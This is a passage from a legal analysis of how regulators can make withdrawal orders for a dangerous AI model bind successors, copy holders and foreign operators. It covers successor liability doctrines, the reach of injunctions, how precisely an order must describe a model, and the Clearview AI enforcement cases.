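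The Court had to decide whether the new company must bargain with Sterlingwale's union. It applied a test of "substantial continuity", the phrase FMCSA now uses for reincarnated trucking firms, and compared the two companies' business, jobs, working conditions, supervisors, production process, products and customers. The seven-month gap, the new name and the decision to drop part of the old business were not decisive. The Court also thought the result fair because it depended largely on the new company's own choices. The company could have avoided the duty to bargain by not hiring mostly former Sterlingwale staff.

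A buyer can inherit a business's labour obligations even in a forced sale. The Eighth Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, enforced a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) order against a company that had bought a car-glass business from a receiver, a person appointed to take charge of a debtor's property. A creditor had forced the sale and promised to cover any liability the buyer might have to the NLRB.

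### Economic continuity in the EU

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that may include several companies, so its rule on successors depends less on legal form. Linklaters' *The CJEU finds that economic successors are liable for cartel damages claims* explains that the principle of economic continuity exists to stop companies from escaping fines by restructuring.

The leading case, *Skanska* (C-724/17), concerned a cartel in the Finnish asphalt market. Skanska bought Sata-Asfaltti, a cartel member, in 2000. Sata-Asfaltti was dissolved in 2002 and its remaining business passed to Skanska, according to Covington's *Economic successors can be held liable for damages resulting from Article 101* (2019). The city of Vantaa, which had paid inflated prices, later sought compensation. In March 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies that buy all the shares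 in cartel members, dissolve them and continue their business may be liable for the damage. The Supreme Court of Finland applied the ruling to the case in *KKO:2019:90* (2019). Before *Skanska*, the Court of Justice had applied this principle only to fines, according to Dittmar & Indrenius' *European Court of Justice confirms that liability for antitrust damages can follow*.

The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, but it arose from a narrow situation in which Skanska bought a company and then closed it. Buying assets is usually safer than buying shares, and Steptoe advises companies that suspect a competition violation to consider it. Steptoe adds that liability will probably still transfer if the seller has put the assets into a new company created for the sale.

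Similarly, under EU law on state subsidies, a government that must recover an unlawful subsidy can pursue a company that has taken over the recipient's activity and kept the competitive advantage, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ticket to ride*. The AI Act has no such express rule. One would matter less for stop orders than for fines, because Article 79 lets an authority issue a new order to whoever now operates the system.

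### Does inheriting obligations prevent rescues?

A common objection to broad successor liability is that it deters buyers who could save a struggling business. The Indiana Supreme Court thought it would be perverse to penalise a buyer for keeping Nello open and its employees in work. If the bank had seized Nello's assets instead, the unpaid contractor would still have received nothing.

The Supreme Court of Michigan rejected this objection. It pointed out that companies still merge even though the merged company takes on every liability. Buyers can take out insurance, pay less, ask the seller for an indemnity, or have part of the price held back in case a claim arises.

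Which court is right depends on how much the business owes. Suppose a company is worth $40 million as a running business and $10 million broken up. If it owes $30 million, inheriting the debts does no harm, because a buyer can take them on and still pay $10 million. If it owes $60 million, a buyer who inherited everything would pay nothing, so the creditors would break the company up and share $10 million. A buyer who inherited none of the debts might pay $40 million, all of which would go to the creditors. The objection is therefore good when the company is insolvent or nobody can estimate its debts, but weak when the company is solvent.

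It is also weak when applied to a duty to keep a dangerous model off the market. If a buyer did not inherit that duty, the sale would undo the order. If the buyer did inherit it, the business would sell for less, but only by the amount the buyer could have earned from the banned model. A sensible rule would leave an old fine with the seller after a sale at a fair price, but pass the duty to whoever acquires the model.

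### What a bankruptcy sale clears

Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a court approve the sale of a bankrupt company's property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. Buyers pay more for this protection, and the creditors share the proceeds. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that the protection covered employment discrimination claims against the airline TWA, so American Airlines did not inherit them when it bought TWA's assets.

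Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, an article on AI bankruptcies, says that a sale order can free a buyer from liability for the bankrupt company's past acts, but not for the buyer's own use of the model. For example, if the bankrupt company trained a model on material it had no right to use, a buyer who runs the model may itself be infringing copyright. The article stresses that courts have not settled how far this protection goes.

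Environmental law supports the same distinction. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the US Supreme Court treated a polluter's obligation to pay for cleaning up a site as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel. But it said that anyone who later possessed the site, including someone who bought it from the bankruptcy trustee, would have to obey Ohio's environmental laws.

By analogy, an unpaid AI fine would stay with the bankrupt company, and a general law against supplying dangerous models would bind the buyer. An order that names only the bankrupt company is harder to classify. The regulator could argue that the order merely applies the general law to this model, while the buyer could argue that it was a personal command to the old company and that the sale freed the buyer from it. To avoid this dispute, the regulator could ask the bankruptcy court to approve the sale only on condition that the buyer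 obeys the order.

### Licence-and-hire deals

In some recent AI deals, a large technology firm gains most of a start-up's capability without buying the company. It hires the start-up's leading engineers and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The start-up continues as a separate company. Hutchinson (2026), in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*, calls such a deal "practically an acquisition". Others call it a reverse acquihire.

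Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI in March 2024 set the pattern for hiring a startup's staff and licensing its technology. *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026) describes how nearly all of Inflection's 70 employees moved to Microsoft. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. Inflection appointed new managers and switched from offering a consumer chatbot to selling its technology to businesses. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024, and Google made one worth $2.7 billion with Character.AI that August. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license Contextual AI's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

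Hutchinson says companies structured these deals this way because they were competing fast for AI talent and wanted to avoid merger review, which can take months. The licence fee also gives the start-up's investors some money, which makes them less likely to sue the founders for leaving. The deals were unrelated to withdrawal orders.

Regulators have begun to consider the substance of such deals, not just their form, but only for competition purposes. Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said in January that the agency was watching these deals more closely. Fridman argues that existing law allows the government to treat them as purchases of a start-up's know-how and to require advance notice. Regulators would consider the price, the number of people who move, and whether the larger firm takes over what the start-up used to do. The last two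 factors resemble the continuity tests in labour law, but a duty to notify regulators of a deal is much lighter than a duty to obey orders issued against the start-up or pay its debts.

### One order and five transfers

No published ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply any of these tests to an AI developer, and no scholarship appears to address the question directly. Hutchinson and Fridman write about merger review, and Spencer Fane about bankruptcy. A hypothetical case can at least show what result each test would produce.

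Alder, an American company with 20 engineers, sells several coding tools. One of them runs on Quill, a model whose weights Alder has never published. A regulator finds that Quill can write working attack code, orders Alder and its "successors and assigns" to withdraw the model, and fines Alder $30 million. Alder then passes the weights on in one of five ways. Some months later, a fault in code that Quill wrote before the order injures a hospital patient.

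| Test | (a) Founders' new company pays $1,000 | (b) Rival pays a fair price | (c) Large firm takes a licence and hires staff | (d) Buyer in a bankruptcy sale | (e) Stranger downloads published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Possible: the token price is a sign | Only if the rival agreed | Only if the firm agreed | Only what the buyer accepted | No |
| De facto merger | Likely | No: cash, and no shared owners | No: Alder still exists | No: no shared owners | No |
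| Mere continuation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Fraud | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely: a court approved the sale | No |
| Continuity of enterprise (injuries only) | Yes | Likely, if Alder dissolves | No: Alder still exists | Doubtful | No |
| Product line (injuries only) | Yes | Likely, if Alder dissolves | No: the patient can sue Alder | Doubtful | No |
| Substantial continuity (labour law, by analogy) | Yes | Likely, if the rival knew of the order | Arguable | Arguable | No |
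| Economic continuity (EU competition law, by analogy) | Yes | Possible, if Alder dissolves | Unlikely while Alder trades | Unlikely at a fair price | No |

The answers for injuries assume that a court accepts Quill as a product.

(a) The founders own the new company, move 18 engineers and all the customers to it, and dissolve Alder. The traditional exceptions were made for this case. The owners are the same, the price is a token, and nothing remains to pay the fine. The new company would probably owe the $30 million, and the patient could sue it. The withdrawal order should bind it too. In *Golden State*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that an NLRB order can apply to "a disguised continuance of the old employer". Texas does not have the mere continuation exception, so the regulator there would have to rely mainly on proving fraud.

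(b) The rival pays $40 million for the whole business, hires 12 of the engineers and keeps selling Quill. Alder pays the fine from the proceeds, distributes the remaining $10 million to its shareholders and dissolves. None of the four exceptions applies, but the fine doesn't need one because Alder has already paid it. The patient is worse off because Alder no longer exists. The patient's claim against the rival would be much stronger in California or Michigan than in Florida.

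The regulator could argue that, under *Golden State*, the order binds the rival because the rival knew of it and continued the business. If the regulator's statute does not allow that argument, it must issue a new order to the rival. That should not take long, because Quill has not changed and the regulator already has the evidence. But unless the regulator has an emergency power, the rival could sell Quill in the meantime.

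(c) The large firm pays $25 million for a non-exclusive licence to Alder's models and hires 17 of the engineers. Alder keeps three engineers and starts work on something else. Alder still exists, owes the fine, and can pay most of it from the licence fee. The patient can also sue Alder. The traditional exceptions therefore do not apply, even though almost everything that made Alder capable has moved to the firm. Under the labour-law test, the regulator could point to the staff and the model, and the firm could reply that it bought neither the company nor its customers.

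The regulator has a simpler option if the withdrawal order forbids Alder to supply Quill to anyone. Licensing the weights then breaches the order, as do the sales to the founders' company and the rival. The regulator can punish Alder for the transfer and, if the large firm puts Quill into service, issue a new order to that firm.

(d) Alder goes bankrupt, and an unconnected buyer pays $15 million for its assets in a sale "free and clear" of claims. The regulator shares the $15 million with Alder's other creditors and may recover only a small part of the fine. The patient might still be able to sue the buyer, because American courts have hesitated to bar claims by people who were injured after a sale and had no chance to object to it. The buyer must obey any general law on dangerous models, but could dispute whether it inherited the order. If the buyer was a front for the founders, the regulator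 could ask the court to refuse or reopen the sale.

(e) Alder publishes Quill's weights. Eight days later Erin, who has never dealt with Alder, downloads them and starts offering Quill from a rented server. She has bought nothing from Alder and has not agreed to pay any of its debts. The two share no owners, managers, staff or customers. Alder still has its own copy, engineers and other products, so it has not transferred its business.

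Every test in the table requires the transfer of a business, or at least of most of what made it work. Publication transfers a capability but not the business. Alder may have broken the order by publishing, and the regulator can fine it again, but Erin is not Alder's successor, even if she knew of the order. To inherit the obligation, All American had to know of the unremedied wrong, but it had also taken over the company that committed it.

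The regulator might rely on a different passage in *Golden State*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted there that a person who acquires an interest in property during a lawsuit about it can be bound by the judgment, even without knowing of the suit. Erin's download might count as acquiring an interest in Quill. But the Court used that principle to bind a company that had bought an entire business, and Erin has only a copy, which thousands of others may also have. A court that treated her as Alder's successor would have to treat them all the same way, including people who downloaded the file and never ran it. The regulator would need a separate order against Erin, or a law that applies to everyone who serves the model.

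## Who besides the named company must obey an order?

A company that buys another's business can escape the seller's fine and still have to obey a stop order against the seller, because different rules apply to debts and commands. A fine is a debt, which a company can inherit without knowing about it. A stop order is a command, which American courts enforce by punishing disobedience as contempt, with fines and sometimes prison, but they punish only people who knew about the order. Suppose a rival pays a fair price for most of the business of Alder, the imaginary company that had to withdraw its coding model Quill. The rival doesn't owe Alder's fine, but it would be in contempt if a court had ordered the withdrawal and the rival knowingly helped Alder keep Quill on sale.

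Agencies issue many stop orders, and the agency's statute determines whom they bind. But an American agency often has to ask a court to enforce its order. The court then issues an injunction, a command to do or not do something, and the limits on injunctions apply.

### Insiders, helpers and strangers

Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(d)(2) (*Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*), a federal injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with any of them. Each must have actual notice of the order to be bound. Notice by email would be enough.

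An Alder engineer who knows of the injunction and uploads Quill for the founders is therefore in contempt, and an outside contractor who knowingly does the same would be too. An injunction can also bind service providers. After a court shut down the music service Grooveshark, other people launched copies of it. According to LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, a New York court held in 2015 that a service provider who knew of the injunction against them and directly assisted them was acting in concert with them, even if its service was automated.

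An order does not bind a stranger who independently does what it forbids. In the Second Circuit's *Alemite Mfg. Corporation v. Staff* (1930), a company had sued four men named Staff for infringing its patent. John Staff swore that the business was his alone, so the court dismissed the case against Joseph, his salesman, and ordered John and his "agents, employees, associates and confederates" to stop. Joseph later left, opened his own business and infringed the same patent. The trial judge fined Joseph for contempt, but found that John had no part in the new infringement.

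The appeal court reversed. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large", however broadly it words its order. An outsider is in contempt only if they help the defendant disobey or are legally identified with the defendant. Hand reasoned that a person accused of contempt cannot argue that the order was wrong, so Joseph would have been punished without a chance to defend himself on the patent. The patent owner could still sue him, but only in a new case.

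Whether an order binds someone who holds a copy can also depend on when they got it. In 1997 a publisher shipped nearly 6,000 copies of *The Joy of Trek* to distributors and shops, which owned the books but could return unsold ones. A court's later injunction against the publisher did not bind the shops, because they had acquired their copies in completed sales before the order and were acting independently, according to LexPlug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc*. People who downloaded a model before an injunction are in much the same position. The injunction is easier to enforce against someone who knows of it and gets the weights from the developer afterwards, because the developer breaks the order by supplying them.

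Agencies often try to widen an order by addressing it to the company's "successors and assigns". The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this by six votes to three in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1945), but said that the words could not extend an order beyond Rule 65. A successor is bound if the defendant uses it to evade the order, or if it joins in the violation. Chief Justice Stone objected that the phrase threatens people over whom the court has no authority, and may frighten off lawful buyers. The majority answered that a company in doubt can ask the court to clarify the order before it acts. Anyone thinking of buying an AI business that is under an injunction can reduce their legal risk this way at little cost.

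If Alder's founders move Quill to a company they have just registered, the case is easy because they know of the order and are using the new company to avoid it. If two of Alder's engineers leave and build a similar model without Alder's help, their position is much more like Joseph Staff's.

### Treating several companies as one

A regulator may also ask a court to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding the legal separation between a company and its owners. The tests vary by state, but American courts generally require proof that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and that respecting the separation would allow a fraud or a similar injustice. Mixed bank accounts and a lack of capital help to prove this, but owning all the shares is not enough by itself.

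*Gilford Motor Co v Horne*, an English case from 1933, shows that a court can stop someone from using a new company to avoid an obligation. Horne, a former managing director, had promised not to solicit his old employer's customers. He set up a company, with his wife and a colleague as its shareholders, and solicited the customers through it. The Court of Appeal issued an injunction against both Horne and the company.

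In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the UK Supreme Court limited veil piercing in English law to cases where someone uses a company they control to evade an existing obligation. A founder who moves a model's weights a month before the regulator issues any order may have had no obligation to evade, in which case a court could not pierce the veil on this ground.

The FTC has an easier route, called common enterprise. It must prove that several companies operate as one business, but not that anyone abused the corporate form. Courts consider whether the companies share control, staff, offices, money and advertising, and whether there is any real distinction between them. If the companies do operate as one business, each is liable for what the others did, and the injunction can bind them all. Suppose Alder's founders use one company to hold the weights, another to rent the servers and a third to bill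 customers. An order against all three would stop them from moving Quill from one to another.

This doctrine works best against an existing network of companies, because the FTC has to bring each company into the case and prove the connection. If a company opens after the judgment, the FTC needs a new proceeding to reach it, unless the company is already bound as a helper or a disguised continuation. The doctrine developed in consumer fraud cases, so another agency could not assume that courts would extend it to an AI safety law.

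### Naming the people in charge

Under Rule 65, an order against a company also binds its officers, but mainly in what they do for that company. An executive who leaves and starts again independently may not be bound. Some federal courts make an exception and bind a former executive who took so large a part in the company's defence that they in effect had their own chance to be heard, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on this.

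Making the executive a party from the start is safer. To get an injunction against an individual, the FTC must show that they took part in the unlawful conduct or had authority to control it. The order then continues to bind that person at the next company. In January 2023 the FTC finalised an order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over a data breach that affected about 2.5 million people. If Rellas later runs, majority-owns or is a senior officer responsible for security at another business that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there too.

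One commissioner, Christine Wilson, objected to naming Rellas, partly because the chief executive of a large company has to decide which of many problems deserve attention. That objection is reasonable when a big firm has made a mistake, but much weaker when the founder of a 20-person company personally decided to keep selling a banned model. A personal order still doesn't bind a relative or an engineer it doesn't name, unless they are helping someone it does name.

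### Injunctions against persons unknown

English courts can go further than *Alemite* allows. In 2003 someone stole copies of an unpublished Harry Potter novel and offered them to newspapers. The publisher, Bloomsbury, did not know who the thieves were, but it obtained an injunction that identified them by what they had done. A developer whose weights had been stolen could ask for a similar injunction.

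The leading authority is now *Wolverhampton City Council v London Gypsies and Travellers* (2023), a case about unauthorised camps. The UK Supreme Court held that an injunction can also bind "newcomers", people who had neither done nor threatened anything when the court made the order. A newcomer who knowingly disobeys is in contempt. The applicant must show a compelling need that other remedies do not meet, tell the court about arguments against the order, and publicise the order widely. Anyone affected can ask the court to change or cancel it. The order must be limited in area and time, and should normally expire within a year unless the court renews it.

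These conditions are easier to meet for land than for a model file. A council can put up a notice at the entrance to a field, but nobody can post one where people downloading a torrent will see it. A court would also have to justify restraining thousands of people, many of whom have harmless uses for the model. An English court might well grant such an order in the first days after a theft, when few people have the weights and none has a right to them. The order would be much harder to justify if people had been downloading the model for a year under a licence that allowed it.

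### How precisely must an order describe the model?

An injunction can bind the right company and still fail because of how it identifies what is banned. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, which ran supply ships, sued with about 40 other companies. In June a judge barred the department from enforcing the suspension. The injunction identified the suspension by its title and date, 28 May. On 12 July the department withdrew that suspension and issued another of the same scope, with a fuller explanation.

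The judge later held the department in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed this on appeal in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013). It accepted that the department had intended to restore the suspension from the moment the judge blocked it, but held that neither that intention nor the new suspension violated the injunction. Even the trial judge had thought that treating the second suspension as contempt would stretch the order too far, and had based the contempt finding on the department's other conduct.

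By the same logic, an order against "Quill 2.0" does not cover Quill 2.1. The comparison makes Alder look slightly better than it should, because the judge had faulted the department's first suspension for poor reasoning, and the department tried to fix that by giving better reasons. A developer that fine-tunes a dangerous model for an afternoon may not have made it any safer.

The US Supreme Court is about to consider whether judges can fill gaps like this. In 2021 a judge ordered Apple to stop prohibiting links in apps to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 per cent on purchases through them, and the judge held it in contempt. In *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld part of the contempt sanctions and reversed part. According to the Federalist Society, it held that a party can be in contempt for violating an injunction's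 "spirit" even if the text does not address the conduct.

In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide whether the Ninth Circuit was right to base contempt on an order's "spirit", or whether the order must clearly forbid the precise conduct. It will hear argument on 11 January 2027. Apple says that four other federal appeals courts look only at the order's text, as IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple's Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports. Epic replies that Apple's standard would mean "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", according to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*. The federal government formally supports neither side but also rejects the "spirit" standard, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026).

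Epic's complaint applies rather well to model variants. But Apple may win, so a regulator drafting an order now should expressly cover variants, which works under either rule. A victory for Epic would not extend orders to unrelated third parties, because the dispute is over what conduct an injunction forbids, not whom it binds.

Patent law takes a useful middle position by extending injunctions to some redesigned products. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), the Federal Circuit said that an injunction against an infringing product also covers a redesigned one if the differences are no more than "colorable" and the new product still infringes. Courts comparing the two products focus on the features that made the original unlawful. For an AI model, they would focus on the dangerous ability, regardless of how many weights had changed.

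### Three ways to word the order

Suppose a regulator wants to stop Alder from supplying Quill 2.0 because it writes working attack code. "Supply" includes handing over the weights. The order could describe the model in any of these ways:

- **By name:** "Alder must not supply Quill 2.0."
- **By lineage:** "Alder must not supply Quill 2.0 or any model made by altering, merging, compressing or further training its weights."
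- **By function:** "Alder must not supply any model that writes working attack code for 20 or more of the 100 software flaws listed in this order."

| What Alder does | Order by name | Order by lineage | Order by function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the same file under a new name | Covered, but Alder may dispute it | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tunes it and sells it as Quill 2.1 | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it still scores 20 |
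| Trains a new model on Quill's answers | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it scores 20 |
| Turns Quill into a translation tool that cannot write attack code | Not covered | Covered, though harmless | Not covered |
| Resells a competitor's model that scores 25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, though the competitor can still sell it |

An order that identifies its targets by name gives the fairest warning but is the easiest to evade. Naming two models was enough to make Anthropic comply in June 2026, but such an order would be a poor choice against Alder's founders.

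Lineage is the best starting point when a company may try to evade the order. The regulator could release the translation tool from the order once Alder showed that the tool was harmless. The regulator could also ban training on Quill's outputs, but would then need records to prove that Alder had trained on them.

The function wording is the only one of the three that covers an independently rebuilt model, but it is hard to draft. Rule 65(d)(1) requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to another document, so "any dangerous model" is too vague. A list of 100 flaws is specific, but Alder could train a model to fail on those 100 and keep the rest of its ability. The judge might put the list in a sealed appendix that only Alder's lawyers and an outside tester could read, as courts have sometimes done to protect trade secrets. Alder could then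 fairly complain that its engineers didn't know exactly what they had to avoid.

A sensible order would combine a lineage ban with a function clause that expires after a year or two. By then competitors may lawfully sell models with the same ability, and a longer restriction would put Alder at a disadvantage without protecting anyone.

None of these wordings would bind Erin, the stranger who serves Quill from published weights. To stop her, the regulator would have to identify her and bring a separate case against her in a court with power over her.

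## What can a regulator do when the operator is abroad?

A regulator who identifies Erin may still be unable to stop her if she, her server and her bank account are all in another country. European regulators have had this problem for years with Clearview AI, a New York company that collects photos of faces from the internet and sells searches of them to police and security agencies. A client uploads a picture of someone and gets back photos of similar faces, with links to the pages where the photos appeared. The campaign group noyb says Clearview claims to hold more than 60 billion photos.

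### What Clearview paid and obeyed

Five European regulators have fined Clearview, and Austria's has ordered it to delete data without fining it.

| Country | Penalty | Order | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, March 2022 | Delete Italians' data | Unpaid and data kept, as of April 2025 |
| UK | £7.5 million, May 2022 | Stop collecting UK residents' data and delete it | Under appeal |
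| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | Delete the data | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| France | €20 million, October 2022, plus €5.2 million, April 2023 | Stop collecting without a legal basis and delete the data | Unpaid as of April 2025 |
| Austria | None | Delete one complainant's data, 2023 | Unclear |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, May 2024 | End continuing violations or pay up to €5.1 million more | Unpaid as of April 2025 |

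The penalties from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. By April 2025, Clearview had paid none of it and had apparently not deleted the data, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. France added its €5.2 million because Clearview sent no proof of compliance within the two months allowed, according to *Facial recognition* (2023) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

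Clearview says the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to it because it has no premises or customers in the EU. DeepSeek made much the same argument in Italy. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also said the company could not delete French residents' data because a photo does not show whether someone is French. Solomon points out that Clearview told the Hamburg regulator it had deleted certain data. This only weakly contradicts Ton-That, since the Hamburg case concerned one man who had identified himself, and finding everyone in France is much harder. But the difficulty is not a good reason to carry on. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality either, and it cut off access for all of them.

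### The British case

Clearview has contested its penalty only in the UK. In 2023 it persuaded the First-tier Tribunal that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because its clients were foreign government agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. The decision depended on a rule, found in both British and EU law, that covers a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory.

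The judges read this rule broadly. Automatically collecting and sorting data that someone may use later can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The rule also covers a company whose work relates to its customers' monitoring. Selling to foreign police forces does not exempt a private company from the law.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the campaign group Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, told the court that only states can claim the protection Clearview wants for this work. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

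If the Commissioner wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether the fine and the order, both issued more than four years ago in May 2022, were justified. The EU AI Act may produce similar disputes because it also covers companies abroad, including some whose only link to the EU is that people there use their systems' output. Even after winning on jurisdiction, a regulator still has to get the company to pay the fine or obey the order.

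### Why fines are hard to collect abroad

The Greek authority could not deliver its decision to Clearview. It sent the papers through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address, but nobody picked them up. Greece's revenue authority cannot start collecting the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. Italy also tried its New York consulate, then asked the FTC to help notify the company. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Guido Scorza, an Italian commissioner, hoped a US judge could then order Clearview to cooperate.

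A foreign regulator would probably struggle to collect a fine through American courts. Most American states have adopted one of two model laws for enforcing foreign money judgments, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains that both exclude fines and penalties. A similar common-law principle, the penal law rule, prevents American courts from enforcing other countries' criminal laws. In 2014 the Second Circuit applied this rule to Brazil, which had used a Brazilian criminal forfeiture judgment to claim $6.8 million held by the US government. Brazil could still ask the US Attorney General to seek enforcement under a treaty on forfeiture, but no comparable treaty covers GDPR fines.

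American courts treat compensation differently from penalties. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* reports that an American appeals court found that a Czech award to crime victims was not a penalty, even though a criminal court had made it, because it was meant to compensate them for a loss. People whose photos Clearview took might therefore have more success enforcing a European damages award in an American court than a regulator would have enforcing a fine, though Clearview would dispute that the European court had jurisdiction over it.

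American courts regularly recognise foreign judgments that do not involve money, as a courtesy between legal systems. A regulator's stop order does not involve money either, but it is not a judgment, and an American judge might see it as another attempt to enforce a foreign government's public law. The regulator would have a better chance if a court in its own country first turned the order into an injunction, though this might not work either.

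### Worldwide or local: Equustek and CNIL

Two rulings on Google's search engine show how differently courts can answer when someone asks for an order with effect beyond their own country.

In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by seven votes to two, an order that Google remove a distributor's websites from its search results worldwide. Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, had accused the distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from results on google.ca, but Datalink put its products on new pages. The majority reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not prevent the harm. Google could ask the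 Canadian court to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

Google instead went to a federal court in California, which ruled that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States because it conflicted with an American law protecting internet companies. A judge in British Columbia then refused to change the order. American law did not require Google to list the sites, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law.

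*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned people's right to have certain search results about them removed. France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for removing such results from only some national versions of its site. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal from the versions for all member states, and measures to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from finding the links on other versions. EU law does not require worldwide removal, and the court noted that many countries have no such right or balance privacy against access to information differently. A national authority could still order worldwide removal under its own law after weighing those two interests.

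The narrower approach is better where countries reasonably disagree, since a government that censors its critics could ask for worldwide orders too. It also works adequately when the harm happens where the user is. It would work poorly against a model that writes attack code, because an attacker in one country can use it against a hospital in another. The Canadian approach fits that danger better, as long as the court can reach someone who must obey. Google had offices, staff and income in both Canada and France, but against Clearview a worldwide order would have achieved as little as a European one.

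### What leverage remains

The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU so that regulators have a contact within reach. Clearview never appointed one, which the Dutch authority treated as another violation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. A representative would have made it easier to deliver documents, but not to collect the fines. Under the EDPB's guidelines, regulators can act through a representative but can hold it liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records, according to Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*.

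The AI Act also requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, except for open-source models without systemic risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will need one too once those rules start. A company that intends to ignore the regulator will not appoint a representative, but the regulator can easily prove this, and for high-risk systems the failure to appoint one will be a ground for a ban under Article 83.

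A market ban puts pressure on customers instead of the operator. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview and warned organisations that they risked large fines if they used it, according to AFP's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). The threat is credible because in 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach Clearview's tool only through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. The bans may have helped keep the company out, but it had never fully launched in Europe, so they may also have done it little harm.

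A court can freeze a foreign company's assets only if someone within its jurisdiction holds them. Suppose a foreign AI company owes a €30 million fine and its European customers pay it €2 million a month. A court could collect the fine in 15 months by diverting those payments. But if the regulator also orders the company to stop serving Europe, the payments end. An enforcer who wants both the money and the shutdown should therefore act before the order takes effect and freeze what the company is already owed.

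A regulator can sometimes reach a foreign company's directors more easily than its money. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, said directors are liable if they know of a violation, have the authority to stop it and fail to do so, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. The authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was investigating director liability, but it does not appear to have penalised any director since. A fine on an American director would also be hard to collect in the United States.

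Criminal law adds the risk of arrest. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria on 28 October 2025. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties, and Austria's data protection statute allows up to a year in prison for certain violations committed for profit or to cause harm. A complaint only asks prosecutors to act. If they charged an executive, a European arrest warrant could make travel anywhere in the EU risky. Extradition from the United States would be much less likely, because it generally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries. The threat therefore matters most to executives who need to visit Europe, and hardly at all to someone like Erin if she is content to stay at home.

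The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power over Clearview than any other regulator. Under a 2006 statute, it can help foreign agencies investigate, and can itself bring a case over harm to people abroad if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States, but it does not have to do either. Solomon expects resistance from an administration that sees foreign penalties on American technology firms as unfair, and US immigration enforcement is one of Clearview's main clients. Private litigation in the United States has been more effective. In 2022 Clearview settled an Illinois case by accepting a permanent nationwide ban on selling its main database to most private businesses.

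### Following a company through its owners

A regulator with power over a foreign company's suppliers also has to stop the company from buying through an affiliate. US sanctions do this with a simple ownership test. When the Treasury blocks a person's property, Americans must generally stop dealing with that person and freeze any of the person's assets they hold. Under the 50 per cent rule, the same applies to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked people in total, even if the Treasury has not named the company.

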